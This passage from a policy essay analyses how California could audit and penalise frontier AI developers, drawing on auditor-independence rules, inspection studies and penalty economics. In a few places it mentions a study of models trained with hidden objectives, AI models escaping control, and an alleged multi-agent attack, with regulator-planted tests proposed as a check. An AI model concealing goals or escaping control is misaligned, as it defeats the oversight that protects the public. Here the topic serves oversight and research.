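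A registered auditor must turn down work if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and what the audit could not establish. The Government Operations Agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

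Legislators relaxed one of these rules. According to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

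SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organisations", and must develop procedures for suspending those that become incompetent or lose their independence. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows the companies they assess to pay them market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version would have given a new state commission the main role.

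Newsom's September order moved the deadlines up. The agency must publish its criteria for the higher tier by May 1, 2027, and finish key work on the register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Neither law requires developers to be audited. SB 813 states this expressly, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as a voluntary framework. The main legal incentive to get an audit is a clause making it "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer might buy an audit to help defend itself in such a lawsuit, but that defence is of little use to a company that doubts a catastrophe will happen or could not pay the damages if one did.

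Audit results may also stay private. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company. SB 813 requires designated organisations to report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but doesn't require them to reveal what they found at any particular developer. In the invented case, an auditor could discover the skipped test and report it correctly to the company without the attorney general finding out. According to Mondaq, auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, so the state could subpoena one, but again it would have to know there was something to look for.

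### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". CalMatters reports that the auditors want the companies to keep working with them. This pressure can affect an audit even if nobody falsifies a result. For example, an auditor might accept two weeks of access when it needed six, or call a serious weakness an area for improvement.

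Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

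Under the November 2026 proposals, California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, which would punish auditors who give in to pressure from developers. The state would also consider having officials assign auditors to companies. That would remove much of the pressure, because a developer could no longer drop an auditor whose findings it disliked.

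An experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked could make a large difference. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 polluting factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

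Because the researchers changed several things at once, the separate effect of randomly assigning auditors is unknown. The repeat measurements may be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can sample a chimney again in a day, but repeating a six-week search for dangerous abilities takes another six weeks and a second team of scarce specialists. If only three organisations are qualified to audit a frontier model, a developer will soon know all of them well, no matter who assigns the auditor.

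Making audits compulsory also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. This can make it harder for assessors to win internal support for deeper changes. Voluntary audits may be more candid, but the developers that most need them are the least likely to request them.

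*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. These levels would help legislators specify how much assurance they require, since "independently audited" could describe either the lowest level or the highest.

### Whether inspections prevent injuries

Better detection is worthwhile only if enforcing precautions makes people safer. Nobody has tested whether it does for frontier AI. The closest good evidence comes from workplaces, where injuries are common enough to measure.

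California's workplace safety agency chose some inspections at random among employers in dangerous industries, which allowed an unusually clean test of whether inspections reduce injuries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business.

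The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often make employers keep more complete logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

The same three researchers later studied federal inspections, again using random selection. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries if it had used better predictions of where injuries would occur to choose workplaces.

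Other studies found weaker effects. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Ling Li and Perry Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that triggered a federal inspection. In the following year, inspections reduced injuries that kept people off work or on restricted duties, but the study found no effect on other injuries or in later years. An early study by W. Kip Viscusi (1979) found no significant effect of the federal agency on injuries in its first years, when inspections were rare and fines were small.

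Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) studied inspections with and without penalties separately at factories in Pennsylvania. Injuries fell by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year for two years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but they found no effect after inspections without one. This seems to favour sanctions over visits alone, though penalised factories usually had more to fix, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. They also found no effect from inspections with penalties at workplaces with more than 250 employees, which weakens the case for expecting similar results from a law aimed at large companies.

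### Publicity, required plans and pollution

Publicising a penalty can change how other companies behave. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about penalties above a cutoff, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared workplaces near those penalised just above the cutoff with workplaces near those penalised just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Frontier developers follow news about each other closely, so a published penalty might have a similar effect on them.

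Of the available studies, Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) examines the rules most similar to SB 53. Fourteen American states had required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it, though most did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories inside and outside those states. Factories that had to write plans cut their toxic releases by nearly 30 percent more than the others, but the difference faded after about six years, perhaps because they had made all the easy improvements by then.

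This evidence favours laws that let companies write their own plans, though Bennear herself qualified it. The factories reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a certain amount. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), she estimated that up to 40 percent of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. SB 53's incident reports also have a threshold, so a fall in their number could be just as misleading.

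Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack reviewed research on environmental enforcement in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (2011) and concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce violations, both at the targeted company and at others. In one of the studies they drew on, Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that a fine against one American paper mill cut violations across its state by about two thirds in the following year, but that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

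More inspections do not always help, though. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. Officials had already been targeting the worst polluters and usually penalised only extreme violations, so the extra inspections mostly found breaches that went unpunished.

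### Measuring safety when the harm is rare

These studies make it plausible that developers will run more of their promised tests if someone checks and skipping tests costs them money, but they provide much less evidence about preventing catastrophes. The researchers could measure the effect of inspections because people get hurt at work every day and hundreds of similar workplaces were not inspected. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and the largest will be subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois at the same time, so there is no similar unregulated group to compare them with.

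Accident counts also cannot show whether enforcement reduces harm. Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe, and enforcement cuts this to 1 in 10,000. Without enforcement, there would be one catastrophe every 200 years on average, and the chance of a decade without one would be about 95.1 percent. Enforcement would raise that chance to 99.5 percent, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law worked.

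Counting smaller accidents can give a misleading picture of the risk of a major one. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had relied on falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a refinery explodes. A developer could likewise reduce its chatbot's everyday mistakes without making its models any harder to use in an attack on a power grid.

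Near misses are more informative if they share a cause with actual disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how likely each equipment failure at a reactor was to lead to core damage, and records it as a precursor if the chance was at least one in a million. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an escaped AI model, but a regulator could record how many safeguards failed, how many were left and how long the developer took to notice.

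The number of reported escapes would still be hard to interpret. If it doubled after a new law, the models might have become more dangerous, or developers might have started looking for escapes. A regulator can avoid this problem by testing the safeguards itself. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that no one could have inferred from the absence of recent hijackings.

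In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A regulator could likewise plant dangerous abilities in test models every year and record how often each developer's testers found them. It could also start a harmless breakout and time the response. If developers caught half the planted problems before enforcement began and nine tenths afterwards, that would be evidence of better precautions, though only against the kinds of failure the regulator had thought to plant.

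## How large a penalty should be when no harm can be measured

If a company skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong, a court has no damage to measure. The state can still work out how large a penalty must be to deter the breach, because that depends on what the company gains from it.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. Let *F* be the penalty and *q* the chance that the state discovers the breach and collects it. On average the company pays *qF*, so the penalty deters the breach if

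*qF* > what the company saves by the breach.

In the trillion-dollar example, the developer with at most $50 billion to lose saves $200 million a year by skipping the precaution and takes on $45 million of extra expected liability, for a net gain of $155 million. The expected fine, *qF*, must exceed that gain. *F* must therefore be more than $620 million if the state catches one breach in four, and more than $1.55 billion if it catches one in ten.

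The $45 million depends on the chance of a disaster, which nobody can measure, but legislators can calculate a penalty without knowing that chance. A developer that thinks a disaster is impossible expects no liability, so it expects to save the full $200 million by skipping the precaution. A penalty of just over $800 million would deter it at the same one-in-four chance of detection, however small the true risk. Legislators still need some view of the risk to decide whether to require the precaution.

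Whoever sets the penalty needs to know how much the company saves by skipping a test, which can be more than the testers' fees. If a $5 million test delays a release by six weeks, the lost sales may be far larger than the fee, and the developer knows their size better than the state does.

### Fining the act or fining the harm

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10 percent chance of bursting, which would do $10 million of harm. The state can fine the company $10 million if the tank bursts, or $1 million for using the tank, whether or not it bursts. If the state always catches the company, and the company cares only about its average costs, the two fines deter it equally.

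A fine for skipping a precaution is smaller than a fine for the harm itself, so it is easier to pay. This matters most when the possible harm is enormous. A developer worth $50 billion can pay $620 million for skipping a precaution, but it cannot pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe. But to set the smaller fine correctly, the state must know how likely the harm is, whereas after the harm occurs it can measure the damage.

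Basing the penalty on what the company saved by skipping a precaution avoids that problem but gives companies less flexibility. When a fine equals the expected harm, a company can choose to pay it if the precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. A penalty designed to exceed the saving removes that choice, so legislators should be fairly confident that every developer the duty covers ought to comply.

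Garoupa and Obidzinski point out in *The Scope of Punishment* that fining acts rather than harms also means punishing more people. In the trillion-dollar example, a developer that skips the precaution has a 1 in 4 chance of a penalty, compared with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the disaster. But there are so few frontier developers that the extra cases would not burden the courts much.

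A penalty for a breach, however large, does not address the danger that remains when a company complies. Even with the precaution, the developer's model causes an average of $100 million of harm a year, and the developer expects to pay for only $5 million of it. The developer therefore has too little reason to consider whether it should release such models at all. Polinsky and Shavell make the same criticism of safety regulation in general. They would prefer to make companies pay for all the harm they cause, even when they take care, but that works only if the companies can pay.

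### How existing penalties compare

Most of the penalties legislators have chosen are far below $620 million. The table gives the maximum for a single violation, with SB 1047's 10 and 30 percent rates applied to two sizes of training run.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $620 million | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation, $100 million training run | $10 million | 1.6% | Cannot deter |
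| SB 1047, later violation, $100 million training run | $30 million | 4.8% | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion training run | $100 million | 16% | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047, later violation, $1 billion training run | $300 million | 48% | 52% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.16% | Cannot deter |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.16% | Cannot deter |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.48% | Cannot deter |
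| EU AI Act, 3% of $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 97% | 26% |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | 0.0004% | Cannot deter |

"Cannot deter" means that a company would still profit from skipping the precaution even if the state caught it every time. The figures overstate SB 1047's deterrent effect, because its final text generally allowed this penalty only after harm or an imminent risk.

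If the chance of detection is one in four, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million deters any breach that saves less than $250,000. A missing document is easy to notice and cheap to publish, so the penalty probably works well for the duty to publish a safety plan. It is much too small to enforce a duty to run expensive tests. The $10 million maximum in the summer 2025 draft would also have been too small to deter this developer.

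The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's sales. SB 1047's would have risen with spending on computing power, making it tougher on a start-up that had trained an expensive model but sold nothing. Neither maximum depends on what a company saves by a particular breach, but American federal criminal law allows a fine of up to twice what the offender gained. For the $200 million saving, that would be $400 million, enough to deter the developer if the state caught about 39 percent of breaches.

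### What counts as one violation

A court can multiply the $2,500 maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law many times over, as California showed when it sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for women. Ethicon had knowingly left serious long-term risks out of its instructions and advertising.

The trial judge in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* counted each misleading instruction leaflet, brochure or other communication as a separate violation. The judge found 153,351 violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of its False Advertising Law, which has the same maximum penalty. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the state wanted, for a total of almost $344 million. In 2022, the California Court of Appeal removed nearly $42 million because the state had no evidence of what sales staff had told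 doctors in conversations. The remaining $302 million became final when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

Ethicon had argued for counting one violation of each law per day instead, which would have produced a penalty of less than $10 million. The judges rejected this because Ethicon had aimed its material at doctors and patients who were likely to use the product. They distinguished an earlier case about a misleading newspaper advertisement, in which another court had refused to count every copy of the *Los Angeles Times*. Counting every copy could have meant a penalty of over $2.5 billion. That court suggested counting the people who read the advertisement or responded to it.

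The maximum penalty in California's case against OpenAI could vary just as widely. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000 for each defendant. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to IBTimes UK, and counting each agent as a violation would make the maximum $1.75 million. If the court instead found that 250,000 people had read a misleading statement about safety, the maximum would be $625 million. A statement on a public website resembles the newspaper advertisement more than Ethicon's brochures, so the state would probably need evidence of how many people read it.

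Legislators can prevent this uncertainty by defining what counts as one violation. If SB 53 counted each day that a model remained on sale without a promised test as a separate violation, a year's delay could cost $365 million. That penalty would deter the developer in the example if the state caught at least 43 percent of breaches.

### The costs of very large fines

Polinsky and Shavell show that if companies care only about average costs, the cheapest way to deter them is to inspect rarely and charge the largest fine they can pay, because inspections are expensive and fines are cheap to impose. For the developer in the example, that fine would be $50 billion, and the state would need to catch only about one breach in 320.

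In practice this would work badly. Juries may refuse to find a violation if the penalty would ruin the company. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offenders more than the size of the punishment. And if every breach carries the maximum penalty, a company that has already committed one has little reason not to commit a worse one. A manager who faces the same penalty for skipping a test as for releasing a model known to be dangerous has little reason, after skipping the test, to heed later warnings.

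Court errors also become more expensive. Suppose the state investigates a quarter of developers each year, and courts clear 20 percent of the guilty developers investigated and penalise 10 percent of the innocent ones. Breaking the law then raises an investigated developer's chance of being penalised from 10 to 80 percent. Keeping the same deterrence requires raising the penalty from $620 million to about $886 million. A developer that always obeys the law would still pay an average of $22 million a year.

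Careful developers may do more than the law requires, in case a court underestimates what they did. They might repeat tests that reveal nothing new, or withhold a model that would have helped medical researchers. This over-caution is worst when the duty is vague. If the law names a test, a developer can keep the results as evidence and has little reason to run it twice.

Large fines also encourage concealment. Suppose the state would discover a skipped test half the time, but only one time in ten if the company also published a false report that the model had passed. With a penalty of $1 million for each of the two violations, skipping the test without lying costs an average of $500,000, while skipping it and lying costs $200,000. If each penalty is $620 million instead, lying saves the company an average of $186 million. To remove the incentive to lie, the combined penalty for skipping the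 test and lying would have to be more than five times the penalty for skipping it alone.

Another remedy is a discount for developers that report themselves. If the usual penalty is $620 million and the chance of detection is one in four, a developer that stays silent would pay $155 million on average. Charging slightly less than that for a confession would make confessing cheaper than waiting, on average, while the original breach would cost almost as much as before. The state would also save the cost of an investigation, and someone could run the missing test before the model hurt anyone. SB 53's penalty section does not expressly offer such a discount.

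### The constitutional limit

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawful and he owed it to a creditor. The government wanted to keep all of it, but the Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportional to the offence, which had caused little harm beyond depriving the government of information.

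This precedent is a problem for a state that wants to fine a developer hundreds of millions of dollars over a missing document. Skipping a test is more serious because it can put other people in danger, but the state might struggle to show how much.

California courts consider how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what similar laws allow, and whether the defendant can pay. Three of these factors weighed against Johnson & Johnson. The trial judge had found that its subsidiary Ethicon deliberately hid risks for nearly twenty years, some patients had suffered permanent injuries, and the penalty was less than half of one percent of the parent company's $70.4 billion net worth. The comparison with similar laws helped the company, because a federal statute on medical devices capped penalties at $1 million.

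If a developer skipped a test and nobody was hurt, the absence of harm would count against a $620 million penalty, as would the far lower maximums in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though the developer's wealth would help the state's case. A penalty based on what the developer saved by skipping the test would probably be easier to defend than an arbitrary large number, because the judge could see why a smaller penalty would not deter.

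### Sanctions that do not depend on a sum

A court can order a developer to run a missing test without putting a dollar value on the danger. But an injunction alone is a weak deterrent, because the company keeps whatever it saved before the order. Courts can also refuse an injunction even after finding serious violations. In the pelvic-mesh case, the trial judge denied California's request for one, partly because Ethicon was already revising its labels under a settlement with other states. The judge also feared that the company would withdraw its products from California, where more than 70 doctors had written in support of them.

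An order to stop selling a model until the test is complete is much more powerful. A developer with $20 billion a year in sales from one model would lose about $55 million in sales a day, or $620 million in just over eleven days. The loss rises with the developer's size without anyone having to calculate it, and the developer can resume sales by complying. However, the order also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, and if the state has made a mistake, it cannot give them back the lost time.

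Disgorgement makes a company hand over what it gained from its misconduct, so it deters only if the state catches nearly everyone. At a one-in-four chance of detection, the developer that saved $200 million would expect to hand back only $50 million. Deterring it would take an order for more than $800 million, which goes beyond disgorgement because it exceeds what the company gained. If the breach also let the company release its model early, a court would have to decide how much of the profit came from the early release.

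These sanctions all fall on the company, and its shareholders bear most of the cost. The manager who dropped the test may already have received a bonus for an on-time release and moved to a competitor. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employer can usually punish staff only by cutting their pay or dismissing them, which may be too weak a deterrent for employees who could do far more damage than they could pay for. They conclude that personal criminal liability can be worthwhile even if the company is rich enough to pay for the harm.

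SB 53's penalties apply only to the company. SB 1047 would have made it easier to identify a responsible individual by requiring an officer to sign a compliance statement. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the statement had to describe how that officer had checked compliance, so an officer who had checked nothing would have had to say so or lie.

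A law could penalise executives who knowingly or recklessly allow a breach, which would be less harsh than the Park rule, which makes them liable even for violations they did not know about. Even so, personal penalties increase over-caution, because an executive may fear prison much more than shareholders fear a fine. A personal fine deters too little if the company reimburses the executive, so legislators would need to forbid reimbursement.
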